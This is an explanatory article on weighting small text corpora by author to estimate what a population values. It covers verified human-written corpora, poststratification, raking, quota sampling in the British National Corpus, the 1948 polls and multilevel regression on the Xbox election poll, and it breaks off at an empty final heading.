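# Reweighting small text corpora by author to estimate what a population values

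## What it means to weight a corpus by its authors

Reweighting by author estimates what a population values from the writing of a few of its members. A researcher gathers texts, finds out who wrote them, and counts how many of the authors express a given value, for example that people owe more to their own families than to strangers. The make-up of this group rarely matches that of the target population, meaning the people whose values the researcher wants to describe, such as all adults in a country. This difference is called the author skew. To correct it, the researcher counts some authors as more than one person and others as less, so that each kind of person makes up the same share of the weighted count as of the target population. Pollsters have long weighted interviews this way, and the arithmetic is nearly the same for texts.

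### Verified corpora

A verified corpus is a collection of texts that someone has checked for human authorship. Hardly anyone needed one before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran almost half a million English-language webpages through an AI detector. In their sample from July 2026, 35% of the pages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. Pew notes that Dolezal and colleagues found the same percentage for new websites in the Internet Archive. Anyone who estimated current values from recent pages without checking who wrote them would be relying in good part on chatbot output.

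The simplest way to check that people wrote a corpus is to look at its date. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses 34,925 abstracts from the journal PNAS and takes them as human because the last of them appeared in 2018. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a much larger reference collection of roughly 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a cut-off of December 2022 wherever the sources allowed one. An early date is not quite proof, since Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found web text from before 2022 with AI-written summaries added. A bigger problem is that a corpus ending in 2022 does not reflect any change in values since then.

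For recent text, someone has to check the contributor or the act of writing, and both checks are slow. The Society of Authors, a British writers' union, opened a scheme called Human Authored to its members in March 2026. After six months, just over 1,400 authors had registered about 2,000 books (Dillon, 2026, *six months in*). Stricter checks have certified fewer books. The Straits Times' *Who wrote your book?* reports about 6,500 titles for the US Authors Guild, which lets authors certify themselves, and about 200 for a French label that runs each book through detection software and has an auditor interview each author. Checks can also cost money. An Australian company charges 60 dollars a title for an author's declaration and a pass through four detectors (Solym, 2026, *Pour 60 dollars, un label garantit des livres écrits sans IA*).

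Research collections with known contributors are of similar size or smaller. *Who Writes What* (2025) uses two short essays from each of 2,569 learners of English. For *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), 333 paid volunteers worked on short stories in an editor that blocked copying and pasting. Keystroke records exist for even fewer writers. One public corpus in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) has 1,447 writing sessions by only 63 people. A language model offered suggestions as they wrote, and only 56 sessions contain no AI text. If each of the 2,000 Human Authored books had 100,000 words, together they would be well under 1% of the size of C4, a common training corpus that has 156 billion tokens according to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026).

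Detectors could ease this limit. When Desai and colleagues tested them on 9,687 human-written English documents, the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none as AI, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Detectors do less well when a model has written up a person's ideas, a category that includes light polishing. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on a sample of 860 documents, labelled the prose correctly in 81% of those cases. Screening with GPT-6.1 Sol costs 27 dollars per thousand documents, so a researcher can now screen recent writing in bulk. But screening doesn't reveal who wrote a text, and weighting it requires some facts about the author, such as age and schooling. Collections with both a check for AI writing and those facts are still small.

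### Authors as a nonprobability sample

Authors enter such collections by volunteering, joining an association or taking paid work on a platform. Statisticians call this a nonprobability sample. In a probability sample, the researcher draws people at random from a list and knows each person's chance of selection, and the basic weight is one divided by that chance. Elliott and Valliant (2017) point out in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples* that this weight is unavailable without a random draw from a list, because nobody can compute the chances.

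Elliott and Valliant also distinguish between the target population, the part of it that recruitment could reach, and the people it did reach. For Human Authored, these might be all British adults, the members of the Society of Authors with a book out since 2020, and the 1,400 who registered. The values represented can change at each step. Dillon describes registered members who worry about the rapid spread of AI, so their books would probably be a poor guide to what the British in general think of it. Checking the writing process may also affect who takes part. In a trial of *Humanly* (2026), a tool that records typing as evidence of authorship, the detailed recording made some writers uneasy, and people who feel strongly about privacy may stay out of a corpus that requires it.

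Adding more volunteers does not make a sample representative. In 1936 the American magazine Literary Digest collected 2.3 million postal ballots, mostly from people on middle and upper incomes, and forecast a landslide for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won by a landslide instead. Three pollsters predicted the result correctly using far smaller samples that they had built to resemble the electorate.

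How wrong a raw average will be depends on a correlation. Caughey, Berinsky and colleagues, in *Target Estimation and Adjustment Weighting for Survey Nonresponse and Sampling Bias*, give the formula for surveys in which some people do not answer:

bias = *r* × *s*ρ × *s*y / ρ̄

For a corpus, ρ is a person's chance of becoming one of its authors, and ρ̄ is the population average of ρ. The two *s* terms are the standard deviations of ρ and of the value *y*, and *r* is the correlation between ρ and *y*. If *r* is zero, the raw average is right apart from chance error, even when some groups are heavily overrepresented among the authors. For example, an excess of graduates doesn't bias the estimate if graduates and everyone else hold the same view.

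### Poststratification

Since the researcher cannot observe ρ, the usual approach is to sort people into groups and hope that the correlation vanishes inside each one. A cell is one combination of author attributes, such as women over 65 without a degree. A population frame, usually from a census, gives the number of people in each cell. Under poststratification every author in cell *c* gets the weight

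*w*c = *P*c / *p*c

where *P*c is the cell's share of the target population and *p*c its share of the authors. The weighted average then equals the sum, over all the cells, of *P*c times the cell's own average.

Take an invented corpus of 500 authors, with age and education as the only attributes:

| Cell | Authors | Share of authors | Share of population | Weight | Express the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
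| A: young, degree | 250 | 50% | 15% | 0.3 | 80% |
| B: young, no degree | 75 | 15% | 25% | 1.67 | 60% |
| C: older, degree | 150 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 60% |
| D: older, no degree | 25 | 5% | 40% | 8 | 32% |

In all, 343 of the 500 authors express the value, so the raw figure is 68.6%. The poststratified figure is

0.15 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.40 × 32 = 51.8%.

Reweighting has turned a majority of more than two to one into a near-even split without changing anyone's text. Young graduates, who favor the value most, wrote half of the corpus but are 15% of the population. Older people without a degree are the largest group in the country but supplied 25 authors.

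This calculation needs the population share of every cell. Often the researcher has only the totals for each attribute. In this example, those would be that 40% of people are young and 35% have a degree, with no table that crosses the two. Raking needs only those totals. The researcher scales the weights until the age groups match the population, then scales them again until education matches. The second step slightly disturbs the age match, so the researcher repeats both steps until age and education match at the same time. In the example, raking gives 52.1%, very close to the 51.8% that the true cell shares give, even though it assigns young graduates a share of 10.9% instead of 15%. The errors in the shares nearly cancel because support is higher among graduates by a broadly similar amount in both age groups, 20 points among the young and 28 among the older. If support had been higher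 among graduates in one age group and lower in the other, the raking estimate could have been much further off.

Raking is appealing because it needs little population data. Caughey and colleagues count 55 population shares for raking on gender, three racial categories and the 50 US states, compared with 300 for every combination of the three variables. Raking can also be used when a cell has no authors, whereas poststratification would require the researcher to merge cells. When a cell has only a few people, pollsters can also use multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), in which a model estimates each cell's average before the weighting.

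### One author, one weight

People differ enormously in how much they write, so a corpus doesn't count them equally, as a census does. *Scaling laws in geo-located Twitter data* (2017) covers 311,843 users who had posted tweets with a place tag. The 114,565 users with at least ten such tweets wrote 96% of the 14.2 million total. An average over these tweets would therefore give 96% of the weight to little more than a third of the users.

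The unit of weighting has to be the author. If an author has weight *w* and has written *t* texts, each text gets weight *w*/*t*. This is equivalent to averaging each author's texts and then weighting the averages, as studies of social media tend to do. *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (2019) pools each user's tweets, converts the word counts into relative frequencies, and applies one weight per user. *Mapping Language Literacy At Scale* (Lin et al., 2023), which estimates literacy from Facebook posts, divides each user's count of certain marker words by that user's number of posts before averaging over users.

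The correction can vanish if the researcher gives every text its author's full weight instead of dividing that weight among the author's texts. Suppose that each of the 250 young graduates in the example wrote ten texts that agree with one another, and that everybody else wrote one. Then 77.9% of the texts express the value, compared with 68.6% of the authors. Giving every text its author's full weight produces an estimate of 68.0%, almost exactly the uncorrected figure for authors. The weight of 0.3 should have reduced the young graduates to 15% of the total, but with ten texts each they make up 64%.

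Weights calculated from each cell's share of the texts restore the sizes of the cells, but prolific authors still count for more than others within a cell. If one of the 25 older authors without a degree had written half of that cell's texts, that person would represent 20% of the population. Counting texts also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Ten essays by one author can show more reliably what that author thinks, but they don't add anyone to the sample.

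### The cost in precision

In the poststratified estimate, 25 people have 40% of the weight. If one more of them had expressed the value, the estimate would have risen by 1.6 points, compared with 0.06 points for one more young graduate.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a general measure of this cost in 1965. In the form in which Ferreira (2026), in *weightflow*, writes it, the design effect for a sample of *n* people is

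deff = *n* × Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)²

and the effective sample size is *n* / deff. The effective sample size is the size of an equally weighted random sample that would give the same sampling precision. In the example the weights add up to 500 and their squares to 1,897.5, of which cell D alone accounts for 1,600. The design effect is about 3.8 and the effective sample size about 132. As far as precision goes, the researcher might as well have thrown away 368 authors.

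Poststratification also roughly doubles the standard error, which gives the typical size of chance error. For the raw figure, the standard error is √(0.686 × 0.314 / 500), or 2.1 points. For the poststratified figure, each cell contributes *P*c² × *y*c(1 − *y*c) / *n*c to the variance, where *y*c is the share of its authors who express the value and *n*c is their number. The square root of the sum is 4.1 points, and cell D accounts for five-sixths of the variance. Putting 132 into the simple formula gives a slightly larger error, 4.35 points, because Kish's measure, as *balance* (2023) notes, assumes that the weights are uncorrelated with the outcome. Here they are correlated, because support is lowest in the cell with the heaviest weight. Poststratification fixes the cells' shares at known values, so differences between cells do not add to the chance error.

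The loss of precision is worth accepting in this case. The 95% interval around the raw figure, 64.5 to 72.7%, is narrow but misses the population value if the cell averages hold for the population. The interval around the poststratified figure is wider, from 43.8 to 59.8%. Survey researchers often cap extreme weights to regain some precision, and one rule of thumb is to cap them when the design effect exceeds 1.5. Caughey and colleagues advise against following this rule automatically, and the example supports their advice. Capping the weight of cell D at 4 reduces the standard error to 3.1 points but moves the estimate to 56.8%, which is five points too high.

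Weighting on some attributes makes an estimate less precise without reducing its bias. If 60% of the authors in every cell had expressed the value, the weights would have left the estimate at 60% and still nearly doubled its standard error. An attribute is worth weighting on when it predicts both who gets into the corpus and what they value.

### What has to be true of the people outside the corpus

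All these calculations treat the authors in a cell as a random draw from it. *Theory and practice in non-probability surveys* (Mercer, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) sets out what that involves, using a framework with three elements. The framework comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish causes without a randomised experiment. *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (Mercer, 2017), a set of slides, briefly defines the three elements.

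Exchangeability holds when the sampled people in a cell have the same values, on average, as the unsampled people in that cell. This requires the researcher to know and have measured everything that affects both whether a person enters the sample and what that person values. Positivity holds when every kind of person in the target population had some chance of entering the sample, so that no group with distinctive values is systematically missing. Weighting cannot restore a missing group. Composition holds when each kind of person makes up the same proportion of the sample as of the population.

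Weighting corrects the composition of the corpus but does not help with the other two conditions. An estimate from texts is most vulnerable to a failure of exchangeability, because writing for others is unusual. Suppose that in cell D, older people without a degree, 32% of the authors hold the value but only 20% of the whole cell does. The true figure for the population is then 47.0%, and the poststratified estimate is 4.8 points too high, though still much closer than the raw figure. The standard error would stay at 4.1 points, and no further analysis of the 500 authors would reveal the bias. *A causal inference framework for poststratification* makes the general point that the available data cannot confirm that, within cells, entry into the sample is independent of the outcome.

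Caughey and colleagues describe two ways exchangeability can arise. Either everyone in a cell had the same chance of being included, or the people in a cell are alike enough in their values that it makes no difference who was. They expect neither to hold exactly in practice, but argue that weighting can still remove much of the bias if the attributes strongly predict both inclusion and the outcome. Age and education may not predict both strongly. Elliott and Valliant cite a study of Dutch online survey panels whose members were more likely than the general population to vote and to use the internet heavily, and less likely to attend church. Weighting by age and education would correct the shortage of churchgoers only to the extent that those attributes account for churchgoing.

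Weighting can make opinion surveys less accurate. Mercer presents a comparison by Gittelman and colleagues of 17 online samples from 2013, and weighting increased the error in 12 of them. Mercer advises that the choice of attributes to weight by probably matters most, and that demographics are probably not enough.

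## The British National Corpus: recruiting speakers by quota

Quota sampling tries to get the make-up of a corpus right from the start, rather than correcting it with weights after collection. The researcher decides how many people of each kind to recruit, and stops recruiting each kind once its quota is full. The British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British English, includes a well-documented attempt to do this. In the early 1990s its makers wanted a record of everyday conversation. Nobody has a list of conversations to sample from, so they sampled speakers instead.

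### Volunteers with tape recorders

The British Market Research Bureau recruited the speakers, according to *Social differentiation in the use of English vocabulary* (Rayson, Leech and Hodges, 1997). The firm used random location sampling: it chose places at random, and interviewers then looked there for people who fit the quotas. The British National Corpus' *Design of the spoken component* reports 124 recruits, all aged 15 or over, from across the United Kingdom. The corpus makers wanted equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers from each age group and each of four social classes. The classes were market-research grades, from AB (managers and professionals) to DE (semi-skilled and unskilled workers, and people living on state pensions or benefits).

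Each recruit carried a portable recorder for two to seven days and kept a log of who was speaking. Recruits told the other speakers about the recording, afterwards where possible, and the project erased it if anyone objected. The project collected about 700 hours of tape. The finished conversational part has 4.2 million words and 153 recruits, because it also includes recordings from a separate project on teenagers.

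Pollsters normally set quotas in proportion to the census rather than equal quotas, so that an unweighted average describes the population. Equal quotas give every group enough people to study, but an average over all the groups still needs weights. In the 500-author example, equal quotas would put 125 authors in each cell, and the weights would be between 0.6 and 1.6.

The recruiters met the target for sex almost exactly, with 75 women and 73 men. They missed the target for class, recruiting 59 people from AB and only 20 from DE. The teenagers may account for much of the AB surplus but not for the DE shortfall, because a quarter of 124 is 31, and DE would have reached only 27 even if all seven recruits of unknown class had belonged to it.

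The quotas also applied only to the people carrying the recorders, who taped more than a thousand others whom nobody had selected. Rayson and colleagues count 561 women and 536 men among the speakers. Women were 51% of the speakers but spoke 60% of the words, because they took more turns and slightly longer ones. Even with a perfect quota of people, each group's share of the words would not have matched its share of the speakers. An estimate of what speakers value would still have to give each speaker one weight, however much they said.

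The British National Corpus guide concedes that 1,000 recruits would have been statistically better than 124, but the team would then have had to transcribe 50 to 100 million words. With 124 recruits, they could not set a quota for every combination of attributes, because two sexes, five adult age groups, four classes and three broad regions make 120 combinations, or about one recruit for each. They therefore didn't try to cover the full range of ages and classes within each region.

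### The Spoken BNC2014

Twenty years later, a team from Lancaster University and Cambridge University Press built a successor without quotas. *The Spoken BNC2014* (Love, Dembry and colleagues, 2017) explains that the team took the recordings people offered and watched the totals for serious gaps. When a group fell short, the team aimed Facebook and Twitter advertisements, press releases or university campaigns at it. National media campaigns brought in volunteers, who recorded conversations on their own phones for £18 an hour. Between 2012 and 2016 the team collected 1,251 recordings of 668 speakers, totalling 11.5 million words.

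The team also recorded far more about each speaker. Every speaker filled in a form on age, gender, occupation, education, nationality, birthplace, current home and languages, and described their own accent. The team paid nobody until all the forms for a recording were complete. In the earlier corpus, recruits had supplied the details of the people they taped, and these were often missing or unreliable. For weighting speakers, the fuller information may be a bigger improvement than the extra words, because a speaker of unknown age or class cannot be assigned to a weighting cell.

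Love and colleagues judge the new corpus better balanced than the old one. Northern and southern speakers are well matched, and the targeted campaigns brought in more elderly people. But the corpus has very few speakers from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The team accepted this gap because other corpora cover those countries. That is reasonable for linguistic research, but it would not help someone estimating what British people value. People in routine and semi-routine jobs were also less likely to volunteer than others, even though participants were paid.

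Because of that reluctance, Love and colleagues doubt that quotas would have produced a better balance. They also think a strict sampling plan could have reduced the corpus to about a tenth of its size. The DE shortfall in the 1990s supports their doubt, since recruiters can miss a quota if people refuse to take part.

### What a filled quota leaves open

Filling quotas fixes the margins (the totals for each attribute separately) but not the combinations of attributes. In the 500-author example, quotas of 40% young people and 35% graduates would allow young graduates to make up anywhere from zero to 35% of the sample. Across that range the estimate would move only from 53.0% to 50.2%, because education makes a similar difference at both ages. The greater danger is that the people who fill a quota differ from those they are meant to represent.

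The American presidential polls of 1948 are the classic warning. Archibald Crossley, George Gallup and Elmo Roper had all named the right winner in 1936. In 1948 all three used quotas, and all three forecast that the Republican Thomas Dewey would beat President Harry Truman. Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* gives these percentages:

| Candidate | Crossley | Gallup | Roper | Result |
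|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman | 45 | 44 | 38 | 50 |
| Dewey | 50 | 50 | 53 | 45 |
| Others | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

Truman won by five points, after the pollsters had him losing by between five and fifteen.

Igo (2006), in *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy*, describes Gallup's staff of about 1,100 interviewers in 1940 as well-educated, white-collar part-timers whom he trained by post. Their instructions set how many people to question by income, sex and age, but left them to find those people. Because asking about income seemed rude, they guessed it from the neighborhood, the respondent's clothes or the presence of a refrigerator. Igo cites research from 1944 that attributed much of the polls' lean towards white-collar and Republican respondents to middle-class interviewers' reluctance to approach the poorest people. An interviewer could fill the low-income quota with the better-off and more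 approachable people in that group, and the totals would not show the bias.

The quotas also did not cover everything that mattered. The American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946) lists the influences on opinion that pollsters then thought most important: region, type of community, standard of living, sex and age. Interviewers usually asked about schooling too, but it was not on the main list, so a sample could match the country on all five attributes and still contain too many educated people.

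It is hard to tell how much of the 1948 error came from the quotas. In Time's *Opinion situation wanted*, Gallup blamed undecided voters and supporters of the third-party candidate Henry Wallace who ended up voting for Truman. Late changes like these would have caused errors in a poll of a random sample too. Roper said he did not know what had gone wrong. The Social Science Research Council, an American research body, appointed a committee whose full findings appeared in Mosteller's *The pre-election polls of 1948* (1949). The committee blamed both how the pollsters selected and interviewed respondents and how they made their forecasts, in which they misjudged undecided voters and missed late shifts.

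The committee did not make quotas the main issue, but this is weak evidence that quotas were sound. In a 2018 article on the affair, Lusinchi argues that the council had a reason to play down the dispute between users of quotas and advocates of random sampling. Congress was debating whether a new National Science Foundation should include the social sciences, and the council did not want to advertise a quarrel among survey researchers. Lusinchi also points out that Gallup's 1936 forecast was off by seven points, more than in 1948. Observers had praised its accuracy because it named the right winner.

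### Quotas through online advertising

Online advertising seems to offer tighter control, because a researcher can aim each advertisement at a particular group. For *When Quotas Meet Algorithms*, Weiss (2026) tried to recruit 1,000 Germans aged 18 to 29 through Instagram in December 2023. The campaign had eight sets of advertisements, one for each combination of two age bands, two sexes and East or West Germany. Every set started with the same daily budget and the same four pictures.

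After 16 days Weiss had 919 usable respondents in the right age range, at €1.63 each. The two age bands were close to their targets. East Germans were 27% of the sample, against a target of 16%. Only 172 women took part, far short of the target of 480, while the 729 men exceeded their target of 520.

Weiss tried to correct the imbalance during the campaign. A week in, she raised the advertising budgets for women, cut those for men and switched off the advertisements aimed at men in the East. Men kept joining at a high rate. Two days later she switched off the remaining advertisements for men and raised the women's budgets again. Fewer men then joined, but women did not replace them, and recruitment slowed. Instagram's delivery system favors whatever attracts the most engagement for the money, so choosing a target group does not determine who sees an advertisement or responds to it.

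Weights could correct the sex ratio with a moderate loss of precision. Among the 901 respondents who count as male or female, each woman would get a weight of about 2.5 and each man about 0.64, and the effective sample size would be about 585. The political skew is harder to correct, as a disproportionate share of respondents supported the radical-right party Alternative für Deutschland. Weiss withdrew a picture of the German parliament and flag that had attracted the most of these supporters. Their share did not fall, but total recruitment dropped sharply because the picture had brought in much of the sample. Quotas for age, sex and region could not have prevented this skew, since people of the same age, sex and region vote differently.

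### Two hundred authors or a weight of 8

Quotas still have a large advantage over weights in precision. In the 500-author example, each of the 25 older authors without a degree (cell D) has a weight of 8. A researcher who set quotas in proportion to the population would recruit 200 such authors, along with 75 young graduates, 125 young people without a degree and 100 older graduates, so every author would have a weight of 1.

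If the new authors hold the same views as the existing ones in their cell, every approach in this table gives an estimate of about 51.8%:

| Approach | Authors in cell D | All authors | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the existing authors | 25 | 500 | 4.1 |
| Discard authors until the shares match | 25 | 62 | 5.9 |
| Add 25 authors to cell D, then weight | 50 | 525 | 3.1 |
| Add 175 authors to cell D, then weight | 200 | 675 | 2.1 |
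| Fill proportional quotas from the start | 200 | 500 | 2.1 |

Quotas halve the standard error compared with weights alone, but they require finding 175 more people from the group that is hardest to recruit. One Australian label charges 60 dollars a title to check a book. At that rate, verifying one text from each of these people would cost 10,500 dollars, not counting the effort of persuading them to take part.

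Combining the two methods is often the better choice. The first 25 authors added to cell D reduce the standard error by one point, about as much as the next 150 do. Capping the weight of cell D improves precision as much but biases the estimate, which adding 25 authors need not do.

Discarding authors is the worst choice for estimating what the whole population values. It means applying quotas to texts already collected, as a researcher might when selecting from existing accounts on X. Love and colleagues offer a similar subset of the Spoken BNC2014, with roughly equal amounts of speech by gender, age, class and English region. Such a subset makes it easy to compare groups. But in the example, matching the population by discarding authors would remove 438 of the 500, and weighting all 500 gives a more precise estimate.

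Weights are also easier to revise than quotas. If the researcher later learns that churchgoing matters, and has recorded it for each author, they can compute new weights in an afternoon. A researcher who had set quotas without considering churchgoing would have to recruit again or use weights.

Neither method corrects for authors who are unlike the rest of their group. If the authors in cell D hold the value more often than the rest of their cell, so that the true figure is 47.0% as in the earlier case, quotas give the same wrong estimate as weights. The 95% interval around the weighted estimate is wide enough to include the true figure, but the interval around the quota estimate, 47.7% to 55.9%, misses it. Adding authors from the same source only narrows the interval around the wrong estimate. The 175 extra recruits would reduce the bias only if the researcher found them by another route,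 among people who would not have volunteered the first time.

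## The Xbox election polls: estimating cells with few people

When a researcher cannot recruit more authors for a cell with few members, multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) can make the estimate more stable. It uses a statistical model to estimate the cell's average partly from its members and partly from people who share some of their attributes. Pollsters had mainly used MRP to estimate opinion in small areas, such as single US states, from national surveys. In 2012 a team of researchers tried it on a sample of gamers that was not representative of the wider population.

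### A poll of 345,858 gamers

*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues) describes an opt-in poll that ran on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform for the last 45 days of the presidential race between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Users had to find the poll on the Xbox home page and could answer once a day. Each poll asked whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. Before their first poll, users also gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and vote in the 2008 election. In all, 345,858 people gave 750,148 interviews.

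Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The unadjusted answers suggested a landslide for Romney, who lost with 48% of the two-party vote. Wang and colleagues show this error on a graph but don't quantify it, and they compare it to the Literary Digest's failure in 1936. Their adjusted estimate for the day before the election differed from the result by 0.6 percentage points.

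### How MRP works

Wang and colleagues sorted the electorate by all eight attributes at once. Two sexes, four races, four age bands, four levels of education, 51 states (counting the District of Columbia), three party categories, three ideologies and three options for the 2008 vote make

2 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 51 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 176,256 cells.

Fine cells make exchangeability more plausible, because people who match on eight attributes probably vote more alike than people who match on two. But they spread the sample thinly. *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, describes fitting a separate model for each day, using answers from that day and the previous three. Four days produced about 67,000 interviews on average, so at least three-fifths of the cells must have been empty in a typical day's model. Ordinary poststratification doesn't work in this case,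 because an empty cell has no average to weight.

MRP therefore begins with a regression. Wang and colleagues fitted two of them. One predicts whether a person supports either of the main candidates, and the other predicts whether a person who does so prefers Obama. The second has this form:

log-odds of preferring Obama = β₀ + β₁ × (Obama's 2008 vote share in the person's state) + *b*(state) + *b*(education) + *b*(sex) + *b*(age) + *b*(race) + *b*(party) + *b*(ideology) + *b*(2008 vote)

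The odds are the probability of preferring Obama divided by the probability of preferring Romney. The model uses their logarithm to keep every predicted probability between 0% and 100%. Each *b* is a group effect, a number shared by everyone in the group. For example, the age term has one value for people aged 18 to 29 and another for people over 65. The 2008 vote share roughly measures how Democratic each state is, which helps the model estimate preferences in states with few respondents.

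An ordinary regression estimates each group effect from that group alone, so its estimates for small groups can be badly wrong. *Introduction to MRP*, an online guide, gives the example of a survey with only ten Hispanic respondents, none of whom agrees with some statement. The ordinary regression would estimate that no Hispanic person agrees with it. A multilevel model instead assumes that the effects for an attribute come from a common distribution, usually a normal curve centered on zero, and estimates the width of that curve from the data. This pulls the estimate for Hispanic people toward the average of all ethnic groups. The estimate is still lower than for other groups, but by a believable amount. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and it has a stronger effect on the estimates for smaller groups.

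The fitted model then predicts the vote in every cell. For Black women over 65 in Ohio with a given education, party, ideology and past vote, it adds their eight group effects, the intercept β₀ and the term for Ohio's 2008 result. It can do this even if no such woman answered the poll, as long as other respondents supplied information about each attribute.

Finally, the researcher multiplies each cell's prediction by its share of the population frame and adds up the results, as in ordinary poststratification. Adding up only the cells in Ohio gives an estimate for Ohio. The usual government survey doesn't record party, so Wang and colleagues used the 2008 exit poll as their frame, in which 101,638 voters had described themselves as they left the polling stations. The exit poll had fewer voters than there were cells, so it must have missed at least two-fifths of the cells. They chose the 2008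 exit poll over the 2012 one so that the method could in principle have produced a forecast before the 2012 vote, but they did the analysis afterwards, as Goel (2013) acknowledges in *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*.

### How accurate the adjusted polls were

The estimates for states and groups are a harder test than the single national result, whose 0.6-point error may be partly luck. Across the 51 state races, the average error was 2.5 points and the median 1.8. The adjusted estimates differed from the 2012 exit poll by a median of 1.5 points for single groups, such as women or graduates, and 2.4 points for 149 combinations of two attributes. Women over 65 must have been rare on Xbox, yet the model's estimate of Obama's support among them was 49.5%, close to the exit poll's 48.5%.

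Some errors were larger and partly cancelled out in the national figure. Among the 30 largest groups, the Xbox estimate of Obama's support was seven points above the exit poll for white moderates and two points below it for conservative men. An estimate can therefore be much more accurate for a country than for the groups in it. The exit poll is also a survey with its own errors, which may explain some of these gaps.

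Raking would also have removed much of the skew. Gelman, Goel and colleagues raked the same data on age, sex, race, education, party and past vote. The resulting estimates of Obama's support over time were believable, though consistently higher than the average of conventional polls. They warn that raking can give very large weights to people from groups that are rare in the sample, which makes the estimates less stable.

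The political questions mattered more than the demographic ones for following the campaign. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) applied MRP to the Xbox data with and without them. Adjusting only for age, sex, race, education and state, they found that Obama's support fell by six points in the four days after the first televised debate, much as conventional polls had suggested. Adding party, ideology and past vote reduced the estimated fall to between two and three points. For about two weeks after Obama's poor performance, Democrats were less willing than Republicans to answer polls, even among people with the same demographics.

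A separate panel run by the research organisation RAND supports this explanation. RAND paid members for each interview, and about 80% of them answered, so a bad week for one party had little effect on who took part. Obama's lowest figure there was 51%, close to the fully adjusted Xbox low of 50%. In the Pew Research Center's polls, his support fell from 55% to 48%. Gelman and colleagues conclude that demographic weighting alone was inadequate. Similarly, if a public quarrel makes one side keener to write, the values in a corpus could appear to shift even though nobody has changed their mind, and weighting by age and education may not prevent it.

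### Partial pooling with 25 authors

In the 500-author example, 80% of the authors in cell A (young, degree) express the value, as do 60% of those in cells B (young, no degree) and C (older, degree). Cell D (older, no degree) makes up 40% of the population but has 25 authors, 32% of whom express the value.

A model fitted only to cells A, B and C can predict cell D. The odds are 4 to 1 in cell A and 1.5 to 1 in cell B, so among the young, lacking a degree multiplies the odds by 0.375. If it does the same among older people, whose odds are 1.5 to 1 with a degree, their odds without one are 1.5 × 0.375 = 0.5625 to 1, or 36% support. This model has no interaction, meaning that education has the same effect on the log-odds at every age. If lacking a degree instead lowered support by the same number of percentage points at both ages, the prediction would be 40%.

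The researcher now has two estimates for cell D, the model's 36% and the authors' 32%. Partial pooling averages them, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Vasishth (2018), in *Hierarchical Linear Models*, gives the general rule. For a single cell it becomes

estimate = (*n*/σ² × *ȳ* + 1/τ² × *m*) / (*n*/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here *n* is the number of authors in the cell, *ȳ* is their average answer, and *m* is the model's prediction. The variance of a single author's answer is σ², and τ is the between-cell standard deviation, which measures how far a cell's true average typically lies from the model's prediction.

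Let τ be 10 points, or 0.1. For a yes-or-no value, σ² is about 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23. The 25 authors then have a precision of 25 / 0.2304 = 108.5, and the prediction has a precision of 1 / 0.1² = 100. The estimate is

(108.5 × 32 + 100 × 36) / 208.5 = 33.9%.

If cell D had only two authors, one of whom expressed the value, they would have a precision of 8.7 and the estimate would be 37.1%. The table adds a third case, the 200 authors that a proportional quota would have supplied:

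| Authors in cell D | Share who express the value | Weight on the authors | Weight on the prediction | Estimate for cell D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 90% | 10% | 32.4% |
| 25 | 32% | 52% | 48% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 8% | 92% | 37.1% |

The fewer authors a cell has, the more its estimate comes from the model. For a cell with two authors, the estimate would be 33% if neither expressed the value and 41% if both did.

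Partial pooling helps a lot if the model is roughly right. Under ordinary poststratification, two authors in cell D would each represent 20% of the population, so if one changed their mind, the population estimate would move by 20 points. Partial pooling would reduce that to 1.6 points. With the actual 25 authors, pooling cell D raises the population estimate only from 51.8% to 52.6%.

A small cell has too little data to correct the model if it is wrong. Suppose that only 15% of older people without a degree hold the value, because age and education have a combined effect that the model leaves out. With two authors, the pooled estimate for cell D would average about 34%, and the population estimate would be nearly eight points too high. With 25 authors, the population estimate would still be four points too high on average. Ordinary poststratification would be right on average in both cases,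 though with two authors any single estimate would be nearly useless.

The result also depends on τ. With 25 authors, the estimate for cell D is 35.1% if τ is 5 points and 32.7% if τ is 20 points. A large study can estimate the spread of its group effects from the data, since 51 states are enough to get a good idea of how much states differ. But four cells provide almost no information about how far cells stray from a model that already has terms for age and education, so the researcher would more or less have to choose τ, and should report the estimates under other choices.

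This calculation simplifies real MRP. Software usually estimates all the cells together, on the log-odds scale, and allows for chance error in the prediction. Allowing for that error would shift cell D's estimate a little further toward its own authors. The Xbox model was simpler in that it had no separate term for each cell, so respondents influenced their cell's estimate only through the eight group effects. A researcher who wants a cell's own members to count for more has to add interactions or a cell effect.

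### From gamers to a few hundred authors

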